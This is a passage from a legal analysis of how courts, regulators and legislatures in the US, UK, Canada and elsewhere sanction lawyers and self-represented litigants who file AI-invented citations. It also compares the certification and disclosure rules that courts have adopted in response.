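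Nebraska moved fastest, in the case of Omaha attorney Greg Lake. News Channel Nebraska's *Nebraska attorney faces suspension over alleged AI use in state Supreme Court* (2026) reports that 57 of the 63 citations in a brief he filed in *Prososki v. Regan*, a divorce appeal, had errors. Legal AI Governance's *Prososki v. Regan* describes a chart in the court's opinion that lists 22 authorities with problems. One was "Kennedy v. Kennedy", a real case name with an invented reference and holding, which the brief cited repeatedly. Lake denied using AI and said that he had filed the wrong draft.

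On 20 March 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court unanimously ordered the state's Counsel for Discipline to investigate Lake, according to Nebraska Public Media's *Nebraska Supreme Court blasts AI-authored court filings, recommends discipline* (2026). Vaquill notes that the justices did not believe his explanation about the draft but made no finding on whether he had used AI. They struck out the brief and dismissed the appeal, so Lake's client lost his chance to challenge the divorce ruling.

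Legal AI Governance dates Lake's suspension from practice to 15 April, 26 days after the referral. Vaquill cites local television reports that the chief justice signed a one-page order suspending him "until further notice". Such an order leaves the final penalty open.

The Nebraska court could act so quickly because it both heard the appeal and controls lawyers' licences. The justices had already examined the brief and heard Lake's explanation, so they could stop him practising without waiting for another body to examine the case again. In England, Sharp's court had also examined the evidence in detail, but the disciplinary charges had to start with separate regulators. The English arrangement gives lawyers a fresh hearing before people who have not already criticised them in public, but it also means that a lawyer whom a judge considers dangerous may go on practising for months or years.

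Later that spring, Nebraska resolved a related case without a contested hearing. On 16 March, the Counsel for Discipline sent a lawyer named Hamilton a draft complaint accusing him of fabricating correspondence and judicial decisions. He surrendered his licence on 1 June, according to the Nebraska Supreme Court's *State ex rel. Counsel for Dis. v. Hamilton* (2026). The complaint alleged deliberate deceit in a client's case, which is more serious than trusting a chatbot.

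In April 2026 the State Bar of California charged two lawyers over AI-generated citations and reached an agreement with a third, Sepideh Ardestani, the Daily Journal reports. Ardestani, who had worked for a Beverly Hills firm, admitted filing a federal motion with nonexistent and inaccurate citations. The bar court suspended her for a year but required her to serve only 30 days of it, and ordered a year of probation and further training.

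The bar court reached that figure by weighing factors on both sides, according to Law360's *Calif. Bar Touts Crackdown On Alleged Atty AI Misuse*. Ardestani had a clean record over 14 years and was caring for her sick father, but she had not been forthcoming with the federal judge about the errors. The bar court also held that one filing had caused "significant harm" because the judge had to check every citation in it and then keep checking her later papers.

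### Whether referral is a heavier penalty

The known results vary from a rebuke to the end of a career.

| Lawyer | What began the process | Date of result | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake, Nebraska | Court's referral, 20 March 2026 | 15 April 2026 | 26 days | Suspended until further notice |
| Kumar, England | SRA's discovery of the errors, 8 April 2026 | 29 July 2026 | 16 weeks | Struck off |
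| *Dayal*, Victoria | Judge's referral, August 2024 | August 2025 | About a year | No practice of his own; two years' supervision |
| Ardestani, California | False citations in a federal motion | Agreed 6 April 2026 | – | 30 days' suspension, a year's probation |
| Lee, Ontario | False citations and a false explanation to the judge, May 2025 | After September 2025 | – | Suspended |
| Etukudoh, England (no AI) | Wasted costs order, May 2023 | August 2025 | 27 months | Rebuke and £300 in costs |

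All five lawyers with false citations lost some or all of their right to practise, at least for a time, which is a heavier penalty than an ordinary fine. A lawyer who brings in $15,000 a month would lose about that much during a 30-day suspension, the shortest in the table, and that is above the usual range of American fines. The lawyer may also lose clients permanently.

These five are not a fair sample of the lawyers whom judges have referred. The table covers only finished cases, so it leaves out slower ones, including Forey, Amadigwe and Rasheed, and makes the process look faster than it is. It probably also makes the process look harsher, because regulators publicise suspensions and may close minor cases with a private warning. Four of the five lawyers had also made matters worse after the original error. Lake gave an explanation that the justices did not believe, Lee lied, Kumar repeated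 his errors and Ardestani was not open with the judge.

A careless lawyer who admits the mistake at once may fare more like Etukudoh, who was rebuked two years after he had fixed the problem, and whose rebuke was lighter than the original court order. For such a lawyer, a referral mostly means a delayed warning and a long period of worry. The main evidence against this view is *Dayal*, in which the solicitor apologised but still lost his practice.

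Courts and regulators act separately, so each may go easier on a lawyer because it expects the other to be strict. The judge who set Rafael Ramirez's fine in *HoosierVac* noted his disciplinary referral, and the law society's tribunal counted the contempt proceedings in Lee's favour. If a judge lowers a fine because of a referral and the regulator later closes the case without a penalty, the lawyer still keeps the lower fine.

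## Penalties for people who represent themselves

Regulators can discipline lawyers because lawyers need a licence, but self-represented litigants do not have one. These litigants account for most recorded cases of invented authorities: 81% of the Canadian decisions that Zheng counted and 64% of the 100 British entries in the barrister Matthew Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

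### Why they file so many

One reason is that many people go to court without a lawyer. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026) reports that about three-quarters of the twenty million civil cases filed in American state courts each year involve at least one self-represented party. In New York eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer. Self-represented people's high share of the false citations therefore doesn't show that they are more careless than lawyers, and Lee warns against reading his figures that way.

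Lay people probably also get worse answers than lawyers from the same chatbot. A lawyer asking about an eviction will give the model the state, the terms of the lease and the date of the notice, but a tenant may leave out the date without knowing that it matters. Lou and Shin cite an experiment in which models given incomplete prompts assumed the missing facts without saying so and answered 41.1% of the time. The experiment did not test court papers, so applying it to invented citations is an inference. The tenant is also less likely to notice a wrong answer, and Liu and colleagues point out that unrepresented people have no access to commercial databases. Lack of access is a better excuse in the United States than in England or Canada, where free databases hold most recent judgments.

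The penalties in earlier sections were designed mostly for lawyers. Wasted costs orders and the federal statute on multiplying proceedings are aimed at people who represent others. Rule 11 also covers unrepresented people who sign their own papers, but a fine is hard to collect from someone with no money, and $2,000, a small sum for a law firm, may be more than a tenant's monthly rent.

### Warnings and ignored arguments

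Many first offenders get only a warning. Alim Al-Hamim lost a lawsuit against his landlords and appealed with a brief that cited eight nonexistent cases among some real ones. In *Al-Hamim v. Star Hearthstone, LLC* (2024), the Colorado Court of Appeals ordered him to produce the eight cases or explain why it should not penalise him. He admitted using AI, apologised and said he had not inspected the brief.

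The judges did not penalize the tenant. No Colorado appeals court had ruled on penalties for AI-invented citations, the judges had no record of him filing any before, and the landlords had neither reported the false cases nor asked for their legal fees. The judges did refuse to let him file a corrected brief, and he lost the appeal. The refusal probably made little difference, because his complaint had never alleged that the carpet kept him out of any room, an omission that better citations could not have fixed.

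A database kept by the researcher Damien Charlotin has three entries from December 2025 that each record one invented case and one misdescribed case. In two, federal judges in Kansas and Nevada gave self-represented litigants a warning and an admonishment. In the third, a Florida appeals court referred a lawyer to the bar. The lighter penalties for self-represented litigants are consistent with judges considering who filed the paper as well as its errors, but three entries are too few to establish this.

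Some tribunals ignore the false material. Sookman (2026), in *Here is a speech I prepared for the JusticeNet Advisory Board Meeting*, collects recent examples from Canada. Several come from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims and disputes between apartment owners. One owner, Whitaker, cited numerous cases that did not exist or did not support her. The tribunal held that its duty to give reasons did not oblige it to answer arguments with no basis in law, and decided the dispute on the rest of what she had filed.

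Dropping arguments that cite invented cases takes a tribunal very little work and costs the litigant no money. But the litigant may never find out which arguments the tribunal dropped, and it can drop a sound argument because the case cited for it was invented. A lawyer would know to look for a real case that supports the same point.

### Costs and fines

Canadian courts have also ordered self-represented litigants to pay, usually small sums. The amounts below come from *AI in the Courtroom* (Petit, 2025), except for the Quebec appeal, which is from *Quebec Appeal Court dings family self-rep $1K plus costs* (Schmitz, 2026).

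| Case | Amount | What it was for |
|---|---|---|
| *J.R.V. v. N.L.V.*, British Columbia, 2025 | C$200 | Time spent checking partly nonexistent quotations |
| *Lloyd's Register v. Choi*, Federal Court, 2025 | C$500 | Costs, after the court removed the filing |
| *AQ v. BW*, British Columbia, 2025 | C$1,000 | Time spent on irrelevant AI-generated arguments and documents |
| Family appeal, Quebec, 2026 | C$1,000, plus the ex-wife's legal costs | "Deliberate" citation of invented cases |
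| *Specter Aviation v. Laprade*, Quebec, 2025 | C$5,000 | Deterrence |

Two aviation companies asked a Quebec court to confirm an arbitration award against Jean Laprade, 74, who opposed the request. The companies filed a table of eight problems in his papers, including nonexistent citations and decisions. Justice Luc Morin acted under article 342 of Quebec's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a judge punish a substantial breach in the conduct of a case without finding bad faith. Morin held that filing fictitious case law is a serious breach even when it results from simple negligence.

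Laprade apologised and said he could not have defended himself without AI, according to Irish Legal News' *Quebec judge fines septuagenarian for using AI in submissions*. Morin accepted that Laprade had been trying to defend himself as best he could, but called his conduct "highly reprehensible", the broadcaster CKOM reports.

The lawyer in *Hussein* paid C$100, while Laprade paid C$5,000. Petit explains that Laprade's penalty was a deterrent and the others were essentially compensation. That is a fair account of the law, but the result is still hard to defend, because the sum depended on which rule the judge could use and the person with legal training paid far less.

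English costs orders can be much larger. Craig Wright, who claimed to have invented bitcoin, submitted AI hallucinations in an application for permission to appeal. The Law Gazette reports that he had to pay a total of £225,000 in costs. Wright was not a typical litigant in person, and the sum reflects a long campaign of litigation as well as the hallucinations.

### Dismissal

Judges seem more willing to end a self-represented person's case when the invented citations come with other breaches. In *Kruse v. Karlen* (2024), a Missouri court dismissed an appeal over false citations, but the appellant had also omitted the appendix and filed an inadequate statement of facts. The Colorado Court of Appeals compared Al-Hamim's case with *Kruse* and thought his breach less serious. Bandla, the former solicitor who lost his English appeal, had also failed to withdraw his invented cases.

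The Nova Scotia Court of Appeal dismissed *Arbuckle v. Tanner* in August 2026 over AI-generated transcripts, not citations. *Nova Scotia court tosses out self-represented litigant's appeal after he blames AI* (Mach, 2026) describes how a father appealing a parenting order filed an incomplete transcript and got a second chance. The other side found 39 discrepancies in his next version, and the transcriber it named said she had prepared neither version. He blamed the software for the false certificate, but Justice Robin Gogan wrote that the case was "not about a rogue AI tool". His breaches had looked like compliance, which made them harder to catch than a missed deadline.

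Courts may sometimes dismiss a claim because of invented citations alone. National Magazine's *The missing defendant in Canada's fictitious case law crisis* reports that self-represented litigants in Canada have had claims dismissed over nonexistent citations.

### Limits on future filings

A judge can restrict future filings by someone who keeps filing false citations and cannot pay. The response can escalate, as it did for Munchang Choi, a ship surveyor who had lost his job. In 2024 the Canada Industrial Relations Board found that he had misrepresented more than 30 authorities in a 125-page reply. He cited only two Board decisions accurately, both of which his former employer had already supplied. The Board told him that he was responsible for accuracy despite his inexperience, and pointed him to the Federal Court's notice on AI.

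In March 2025, Choi cited "Fontaine v Canada, 2004 FC 1777" to Canada's Federal Court. When asked for a copy, he said he had meant a different *Fontaine*, which concerned residential schools, not the subpoena he wanted. In *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi* (2025), the court rejected this explanation, removed the filing and ordered him to pay C$500, but left him free to file again. Mike Sethi had earlier tried a similar substitution in the Ninth Circuit.

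In April 2026 the same court declared him a vexatious litigant, so he now needs its permission to start or continue a case there. The false citations were a small part of the reason, according to Canadian Lawyer's summary of *Lloyd's Register Canada Ltd. v. Choi*. He had pursued the same dispute before Canadian, American and British bodies. The judge awarded C$3,000 in costs but refused a larger sum, because Choi had disclosed a serious mental illness and a large award was unlikely to change his behaviour.

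English judges use civil restraint orders in a similar way. A litigant under a limited order needs permission to make further applications in the same case, and a general order extends this requirement to other proceedings. The High Court explained in *Atole Timothy Enaholo v Totally Plc & Anor* that a judge who dismisses an application on the court's own initiative as totally without merit must consider making such an order. Wright received a general order. Mr Justice Kimblin made a limited order against a claimant who had ignored a warning that her claim was purely theoretical, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court judge raises concerns over litigants in person AI generated arguments*. He also observed that she struggled with the process and did not have the papers in front of her at the hearing.

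A Texas judge imposed a narrower restriction on Scott Obeginski, who had repeatedly cited fictitious cases. He must attach a copy of each authority he cites to every filing, in any court, and highlight the passage that supports him. The Texas Court of Appeals upheld the order in March 2026, as Volokh (2026) recounts in *Litigant Who Cited "Fictional Authority" Ordered to Include All Cited Authorities*. Obeginski argued that the order restricted his access to the courts, but the judges noted that he had identified no practical difficulty in attaching copies.

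This is the best-designed of the restrictions, because it makes him do the check he skipped and leaves him free to sue. But a chatbot can invent the opinion too, as in *Mata*, and someone without Westlaw may not be able to get a copy of every real case.

In New Zealand, a High Court judge refused to let a director represent his company after the insurer it was suing found an apparently hallucinated case in a document he had drafted with AI. The Lawyer Mag's *High Court prevents director who used AI to draft filing* reports that the judge in *RAP Holdings v Vero Insurance* (2026) was not confident that he could handle the complex legal issues.

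### The same duty, with allowances

Courts hold self-represented litigants to the same duty as lawyers not to cite invented authorities, but differ in how much allowance they make when setting the penalty. In *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Limited* (2025), Mr Justice Constable of the High Court held that false citations are just as unsatisfactory from a litigant in person as from a lawyer, though the sanction "may not necessarily be the same". Sookman reports that Canada's Federal Court held in *Okogun* (2026) that the duty to check AI output does not depend on having a lawyer, because the court has to protect the integrity of its proceedings either way. New Zealand's highest court similarly said in 2026 that non-lawyers should verify what they cite, after a man named Jones cited hallucinated authorities in a family case, according to The Lawyer Mag's *Supreme Court stresses serious implications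 of AI misuse in family law case*.

Ignorance of AI's limits is not a defence, but it often leads judges to give only a warning the first time. It rarely helps after that, because the person has now been told about those limits. Laprade's fine shows that judges don't have to be lenient even the first time.

Courts may also be making less allowance for people who represent themselves. The Colorado Court of Appeals noted that Al-Hamim filed his brief more than a year after newspapers across the country had covered *Mata*. The court also warned all future litigants that they could be sanctioned. Few tenants read appeal judgments, so the warning is much more likely to reach lawyers than tenants like Al-Hamim.

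### Who should bear the cost of checking

Sookman, a Canadian technology lawyer, accepts that courts must protect the legal system but questions whether the rules strike the right balance. People who cannot afford a lawyer turn to AI because it explains procedure, organises documents and drafts forms. They then face duties they had never heard of, and lose arguments or money. The Law Gazette describes Facebook divorce groups where members advise one another to use AI instead of paying a lawyer.

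There is also evidence that AI tools help people who represent themselves. Legal Cheek's *AI is helping litigants in person draft better submissions* (2026) reports that Baroness Carr, the Lady Chief Justice of England and Wales, told a House of Lords committee that many judges find AI-assisted submissions from litigants in person "more helpful, easier to digest". She said they were also shorter. A workers' compensation tribunal in British Columbia, however, complained of needlessly long AI submissions, although the worker it was addressing won his appeal. Both can be true, since the length of a chatbot's output depends on what the user asks for.

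Another argument for leniency is that lay people got the law wrong long before chatbots. In 2018 Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, described self-represented litigants relying on an obscure point of law they had found on Google. But an invented case, unlike a misunderstood real one, makes the opponent search for something that does not exist. Such inventions were rare before chatbots, according to Liu and colleagues. The claim that penalties deter people with good cases is plausible but hard to test, because court records cover only those who filed.

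In a September 2026 speech, Robert Buckland, a former Lord Chancellor (the minister responsible for England's courts), argued that legal fees used to limit how much people filed and that AI has removed that limit (So, 2026, *UK judges urged to apply costs regime to limit AI slop litigation*). A person with a grievance can now generate a claim, witness statements and a list of authorities at almost no cost, but defendants and courts still have to read them. Buckland wants costs orders to provide a new limit.

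Others also worry about volume. Lord Thomas, a former Lord Chief Justice, warned of an "avalanche of legal spam", according to DWF's *AI, litigants in person and the rise of 'legal spam'* (2026). Burges Salmon's *AI and the civil justice system* reports that Lord Briggs expects a "tsunami" of small and medium-sized claims.

Buckland sees no need for special rules on AI, because Part 44 of the Civil Procedure Rules already lets judges order costs for unreasonable conduct. He wants courts to tell litigants at the outset that they may use AI, that they must check every authority and fact and keep documents proportionate, and that they should expect costs orders if their use of AI causes unreasonable expense. He also distinguishes uninformed from irresponsible use. In his view, someone who sincerely believes a chatbot may need some education, while someone who keeps relying on a case after learning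 that it does not exist is "behaving very differently".

The early notice is the strongest part of the proposal because it gives a tenant the warning that Al-Hamim received only after filing, and makes a later penalty fairer. The costs orders would have less effect. Employment tribunals and the First-tier Tribunal account for 45% of Matthew Lee's entries, and under their rules each side normally pays its own costs. Costs orders also frighten people with savings more than people without. In *Taiwo*, the claimant made her applications without paying court fees, under a scheme for people on low incomes, and a threat of costs did not noticeably reduce the paperwork.

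### When someone else wrote the papers

Some people who appear alone in court have had help with their documents from a lawyer, a paid adviser or a relative. If the helper used AI carelessly, the litigant usually suffers for it. Sookman describes an Ontario worker whose paralegal cited two nonexistent appeal decisions and a nonexistent section of the Human Rights Code. The tribunal refused to consider them and dismissed the worker's appeal. It criticised the paralegal, who, unlike an unlicensed friend or website, belongs to a regulated profession.

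Wemimo Taiwo's case shows how hard it can be to establish who was responsible for a false citation. A county court had dismissed her £2 million claim against a lettings firm because she had been dishonest about the claim. Her cousin, Emmanuel Diamond, was her litigation friend, a person who conducts a case for someone who cannot do so alone. When the High Court asked for a copy of a case cited in a March 2025 document, Diamond said that he had stepped back by then and that Taiwo had filed the document herself with help from "various people". The judge, Constable, rejected this as wholly untrue and found that Diamond had controlled the case throughout. Diamond had also signed an earlier document citing another nonexistent case, one that Google's AI summaries would reproduce.

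Constable thought a lawyer might have written or reviewed the March document without being named on it. He warned that any lawyer who does this for a litigant in person may face a misconduct referral or contempt proceedings once identified. He also ordered Taiwo's side to name any lawyers who had helped and say what they had done. Without such an order, a judge may not know that a lawyer was involved.

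A court can sometimes make a helper pay. When Diamond became Taiwo's litigation friend, he promised to cover any costs she had to pay, and a judge allowed the lettings firm to recover the costs she owed from him. The same judge made another man jointly liable under section 51 of the Senior Courts Act, which allows costs orders against people who are not parties to a case. Both orders concerned the costs of the failed claim, not the false citations. Most informal helpers make no such promise, so an opponent would have to identify them and persuade a judge to use section 51, which may cost more than the hours lost looking for an invented case.

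## Standing orders, certificates and practice directions

In *Taiwo*, Constable ordered the claimant's side to name any lawyers who had helped, but only after a false citation had reached him. Many courts now set requirements in advance. A single judge can issue a standing order that covers all of that judge's cases. A whole court can change its rules or publish a practice direction, which some countries call a practice note or a notice to the profession.

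### What the rules require

| Requirement | What the filer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | States that AI helped to write the document | The federal court for the Northern District of Texas requires a heading on a brief's first page |
| Verification | Certifies that someone has checked the citations | The Tenth Circuit will require this from January 2027 |
| Copies or links | Supplies each authority so that the reader can open it | The Texas order against Scott Obeginski |
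| Prohibition | Keeps AI out of certain documents | New South Wales bars it from writing affidavits |

A judge can learn from a disclosure of AI use how someone produced a document, but not whether its citations are right. The signer of a verification certificate states that the citations have been checked, and need not mention AI.

Copies and links let the reader check a citation directly. Since long before chatbots, Appellate Rule 32.1 has required parties in American federal appeals courts to file a copy of any unpublished federal opinion they cite that is not in a publicly accessible database. A link takes less work to provide, and anyone who clicked on the links in Jisuh Lee's factum in *Ko v Li* could tell that something was wrong.

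Prohibitions on using AI mostly protect evidence. Witnesses are supposed to say what they remember in their own words, and a chatbot used to edit a statement may change its meaning.

Some orders combine these requirements. *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, an interim report by the Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, quotes one from Magistrate Judge José Arteaga of Philadelphia. Since May 2025, anyone who uses generative AI on a filing in his cases has had to say so, identify the passages it generated, name the tool, explain how they used it and certify that every citation is accurate.

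### The first American certificates

Judge Brantley Starr of the Northern District of Texas introduced the best-known early certificate in May 2023, the month Steven Schwartz admitted where the *Mata* cases had come from. Lawyers and self-represented litigants had to certify either that generative AI would not draft any part of their filings, or that a human would check whatever it drafted against print reporters or traditional legal databases. They filed the certificate when they first appeared in the case, so it was a promise about future papers, and they did not have to look at it again before filing a brief.

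In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit proposed requiring a similar certificate for each brief, but it dropped the idea in June 2024. Several law scholars agreed with that decision and hoped it would deter other courts from imposing similar requirements, according to Law360's *Tracking Federal Judge Orders On Artificial Intelligence*. Gabriel Fuentes, a magistrate judge in Chicago, had meanwhile withdrawn his own order because he found it no longer necessary and slightly burdensome.

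Other federal courts were becoming stricter. In 2024 the judges of the Western District of North Carolina began requiring every brief to come with a certificate that AI was not used to prepare it and that a lawyer or paralegal has checked every citation. The certificate exempts AI built into standard research services such as Westlaw and Lexis. That exemption seems lenient after *Farris*, because the false quotations in that case came from Westlaw's own AI platform.

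The Northern District of Texas, where Starr sits, adopted a disclosure rule for the whole court in September 2024. The disclosure must appear under the heading "Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence" (Yeary, 2026). The judge can then ask which parts of the brief AI prepared.

*NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification* (Wang, 2025), issued by Judge Nina Wang of the federal court in Colorado, requires every filing to include a certificate saying whether anyone used generative AI to draft it. Everyone who contributed to the drafting must sign and, if anyone used AI, certify that a human reviewed the AI-generated language for accuracy and that the cited cases are real. In *Withers*, the local lawyers signed briefs without knowing that their colleagues had used AI. Under Wang's order, those colleagues would also have had to sign, and the local lawyers would have seen their certification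 or noticed that it was missing.

### Florida and Texas

By the spring of 2026 several of Florida's judicial circuits had their own orders on AI. The state's chief justice, Carlos Muñiz, called them reasonable but said they had created "a patchwork of differing disclosure and certification obligations". On 28 May the Supreme Court of Florida replaced them with one sentence in rule 2.515, its general rule about signatures (No. SC2026-0673).

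Since 15 June, anyone who signs a Florida court filing, with or without a lawyer, has represented that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". The rule does not require signers to say whether they used AI. On the day of the amendment, Muñiz also barred Florida's lower courts from imposing their own AI disclosure or certification requirements, though they may still warn people about false citations. Four days later, Florida's Eighteenth Judicial Circuit cancelled its own order in *2026 Admin Order 26-24* (2026).

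Under the Florida rule, a person who cites a case that does not exist has made a false representation, even if they sincerely believed the case was real. Signers also represent that there are good grounds for the document, but only "to the best of the signer's knowledge, information, and belief". The rule's new sentence has no such qualification. After giving notice and a chance to be heard, a judge can impose sanctions ranging from a reprimand to contempt or dismissal, but does not have to impose any.

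Having to certify that every citation has been checked could be hard on self-represented litigants. Liu and colleagues searched CourtListener, a free database, for cases cited in federal appeal briefs and could not find about one in ten. A tenant without Westlaw may have no free way to confirm such a case, and could then sign the certificate honestly only by leaving the case out.

Texas proposed a similar change a month later. Under the Supreme Court of Texas' *Preliminary Approval of Amendments to Texas Rule of Civil Procedure 13* (2026), anyone signing a filing would represent that they had reviewed it and checked that it was accurate, including that no citation, quotation or holding was invented. The justices wrote that checking a filing matters whether or not anyone used AI. They did not intend the rule to cover arguments about what a real case means.

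The version for Texas appeals adds citations to the trial record. That would have covered the invented witnesses in Stephen Aarons's New Mexico brief.

Texas would limit the penalties more than Florida does. Judges would have to presume good faith, keep any sanction proportionate and give written reasons. Before dismissing a case, striking out a filing or holding someone in contempt, they would have to try a milder sanction or explain why it would not work. Failla, for example, could not have entered judgment against Steven Feldman's client in *Flycatcher* without explaining why removing Feldman was not enough.

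The Texas court took comments until 1 September and expected the rule to take effect on 1 October 2026, possibly with changes. *Commit or Abstain?*, written that month, still describes it as a proposal.

### California's statute and its ethics proposal

California has approached the problem through its professional conduct rules and legislation. In August 2025 the state's Supreme Court asked the State Bar to consider moving its guidance on AI into the conduct rules. The State Bar's *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) would add a comment on the duty of candour, requiring lawyers to make sure that no authority they cite is "fabricated, misstated, or taken out of context".

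LawNext's *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output* (2026) points out that the existing rule forbids *knowingly* misquoting an authority or citing an overruled one. The proposed comment would go further, because a lawyer who failed to check would breach the duty even without knowing of any error. Chung and Roth disagreed on this point in *McCarthy*, where the majority cleared Daniel Pallen of breaching candour because he had never read the decisions he misdescribed. The comment would adopt Roth's view, but only as guidance, since California's rules do not treat comments as grounds for discipline. A second round of public comment closed in August 2026, and the amendment was still a proposal in October.

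The wording of these measures determines which errors they cover.

| Kind of false citation | Florida's rule | Texas proposal | California State Bar's proposed comment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent case | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Name and reference do not match | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Invented quotation | Probably covered | Covered | Covered |
| Real case misdescribed | Unclear | Covered if the holding is invented | Covered |

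Florida's phrase "accurately cited" could mean only that a case's name and reference are correct, or also that the lawyer describes the case correctly. The narrower meaning would not cover misdescribed cases such as *Blackwell v. Eskin*.

The California legislature moved faster than the State Bar. It passed Senate Bill 574 with no votes against, and the governor's office announced the new law on 30 September in *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). From 1 January 2027, lawyers may not file a paper unless a responsible lawyer has personally verified every citation in it. Carolino (2026), in *California bill explicitly regulates attorneys' generative AI use*, quotes the law firm Holland & Knight's view that the rule covers every citation, including those from an associate, a paralegal or an old brief.

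A late change slightly weakened that duty. According to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026), an earlier version referred to "the" attorney responsible for the filing, and the final one refers to "an" attorney responsible. If several lawyers share responsibility, it seems enough for one of them to check, so the lawyer who signs may still rely on a colleague's word, as Peter LoDuca did in *Mata*.

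The Californian bill also requires lawyers to tell the court about their use of generative AI in every document they submit, according to ComplexDiscovery. It amends section 128.7 of the Code of Civil Procedure, California's counterpart to Rule 11, which ComplexDiscovery describes as the part most likely to matter when an opponent asks for sanctions.

### Other American courts

The Tenth Circuit, which hears appeals from Colorado and neighbouring states, posted its rule on 20 November 2026. Lawyers and self-represented parties must certify that a human has verified every authority and quotation they cite. Henderson (2026), in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*, calls the rule unprecedented for a federal appeals court and lists the penalties. The judges can fine the filer, award fees, strike out the document or dismiss the appeal. They can also treat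 the affected issue as waived, so the client loses one argument and keeps the rest. Waiver is a useful middle option between a fine and dismissal, although it still penalises the client for the lawyer's mistake.

Connecticut's state judges adopted a verification rule in June, with penalties that can end a case. The rule applies to citations and evidence that AI produced, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*, so a court may first have to establish that someone used AI. The Eastern District of Texas already had one verification rule for lawyers and another for self-represented litigants. In late 2025 it announced that the rule for self-represented litigants would apply to everyone, according to Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule*. The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District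 of California, in San Diego, introduced a form for both disclosure and certification in *Using Generative Artificial Intelligence in Filings* (2025).

### England

In an interim report published on 17 February 2026, the Civil Justice Council considered whether English civil courts need rules on lawyers' use of AI. Its answer depends on the type of document.

| Document | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
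| Statements of case (pleadings) | None, if the document names the lawyer who takes responsibility |
| Skeleton arguments (written outlines of a party's argument) | None, on the same condition |
| Witness statements for interim applications | None, on the same condition |
| Witness statements for trial | A declaration that AI did not generate the content |
| Expert reports | An explanation of how the expert used AI, and which tools |

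The trial declaration would cover the use of AI to rephrase or strengthen a witness's evidence, but not to transcribe it. The Civil Justice Council cites a 2025 survey in which 20% of 525 expert witnesses said they had used AI in that role.

The working group explained why pleadings and arguments should not need an AI declaration. Lawyers already owe professional duties over what they put before a court, and AI is becoming so common in legal software that it may soon be hard to tell whether a document was prepared with it. Declarations would then lead to questions and delay. The group also worried that naming an AI tool might seem to shift responsibility onto it. Its members disagreed about whether AI in legal research software should concern them at all.

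None of the proposed declarations would have applied to the false citations that Sharp dealt with in June 2025. Sarah Forey's invented cases were in a pleading, and Hamad Al-Haroun's were in witness statements for an application about a time limit. The council relies on existing duties to prevent such errors, though Sharp had said that guidance on those duties was insufficient. Its proposals also leave out litigants in person. The council thought that a declaration from them might alert the judge to possible errors but might also be ignored. It reached no conclusion.

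The Civil Justice Council has promised a final report, but in mid-November 2026 its project page, *Use of AI in preparing court documents*, still listed only the interim one.

The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber changed its forms without waiting for the Civil Justice Council, after the false citations that led it to refer Zubair Rasheed to his regulator. A lawyer must now confirm that the authorities cited exist, can be found at the references given and support the points made. The requirement applies to pleadings, which the Council's proposal would not cover.

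### Canada, Australia, Singapore and South Africa

Since December 2023, Canada's Federal Court has required lawyers and self-represented litigants to disclose AI-generated content in documents prepared for a case. The declaration must appear in the document's first paragraph, and the court has promised not to draw an adverse inference from it.

The court received only a handful of declarations in 2024, among many thousands of filings. Some filers may have had nothing to declare, since the notice does not cover AI that only suggests edits. But Munchang Choi and the lawyer in *Hussein* should have declared their use of AI and did not. The lawyer had to pay only C$100, so lawyers had little financial reason to obey the notice.

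Ontario instead requires the certificate of authenticity at issue in *Ko v Li*. The requirement did not stop Lee from relying on invented cases, but it meant Justice Myers could base his show-cause order on a specific breach.

New South Wales has the strictest of the Australian rules. Its Supreme Court's Practice Note SC Gen 23, in force since February 2025, requires affidavits and witness statements to state that AI did not generate their content. Lawyers may use AI for written submissions, but must confirm in the text that every authority exists, is accurate and is relevant. They cannot rely on AI alone to check this, which rules out the method used in *JNE24*, where Copilot checked Claude's citations. In exceptional cases the court may allow AI to be used to prepare an annex to a witness statement.

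Victoria's Supreme Court issued guidelines in 2024 telling parties to disclose AI assistance to one another, and to the court where appropriate. In 2025 the chief justice of the Federal Court of Australia told lawyers that the court was considering a practice note. Until it had one, she expected them to disclose their use of AI if a judge asked.

Singapore's guide also allows AI and does not require disclosure at filing, though a court may later ask someone to declare that they followed the guide. South African judges had no special court rule to apply when they decided *Mavundla* and *Northbound* in 2025. They relied on lawyers' ordinary duties and referred both matters to the Legal Practice Council.

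### What a certificate adds

Lawyers already have a duty not to cite invented cases, but a certificate is still useful because it gives notice of the risk that AI will invent them. This helps self-represented people most. Alim Al-Hamim learned about the risk only after he had filed his brief in Colorado. A form he had to sign would have reached him earlier than any appeal judgment or judge's web page.

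A certificate can also prompt a lawyer to check a filing. This works best when the lawyer signs it with each filing and confirms a specific act. Lawyers signed Starr's certificate at the start of a case, and it did not require them to confirm a specific act. Even a good certificate becomes routine after a few dozen filings, and a busy lawyer may paste it in without checking.

A certificate's most reliable effect is to make fault easier to prove after something has gone wrong. Suppose a lawyer files an invented case and says they believed it was real. That belief is a defence under a candour rule that forbids only knowing falsehoods. But if the lawyer also certified that they had opened and read every case, they must have known that the certificate was false. Pallen would have found it much harder to defend himself against a charge of dishonesty if he had signed such a certificate.

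In Florida, the signer states that the authorities exist. A breach is very easy to prove but is weak evidence of dishonesty. Under the Texas proposal, the signer states that they "reviewed the filing and verified its accuracy", so a lawyer who did neither has lied, even if every case is real.

### Disclosure or verification

Critics say these rules duplicate existing duties. Holland & Hart's *Do Lawyers Need an AI Law?* notes that California's legislators "are not writing on a blank slate". Rule 11 already covers unchecked citations, and the Fifth Circuit fined Heather Hersh in *Fletcher* after deciding that it did not need a certificate. The objection is strongest against rules that only repeat the general duty, and weaker where the existing duty depends on knowledge or bad faith, because a certificate changes what a court has to find.

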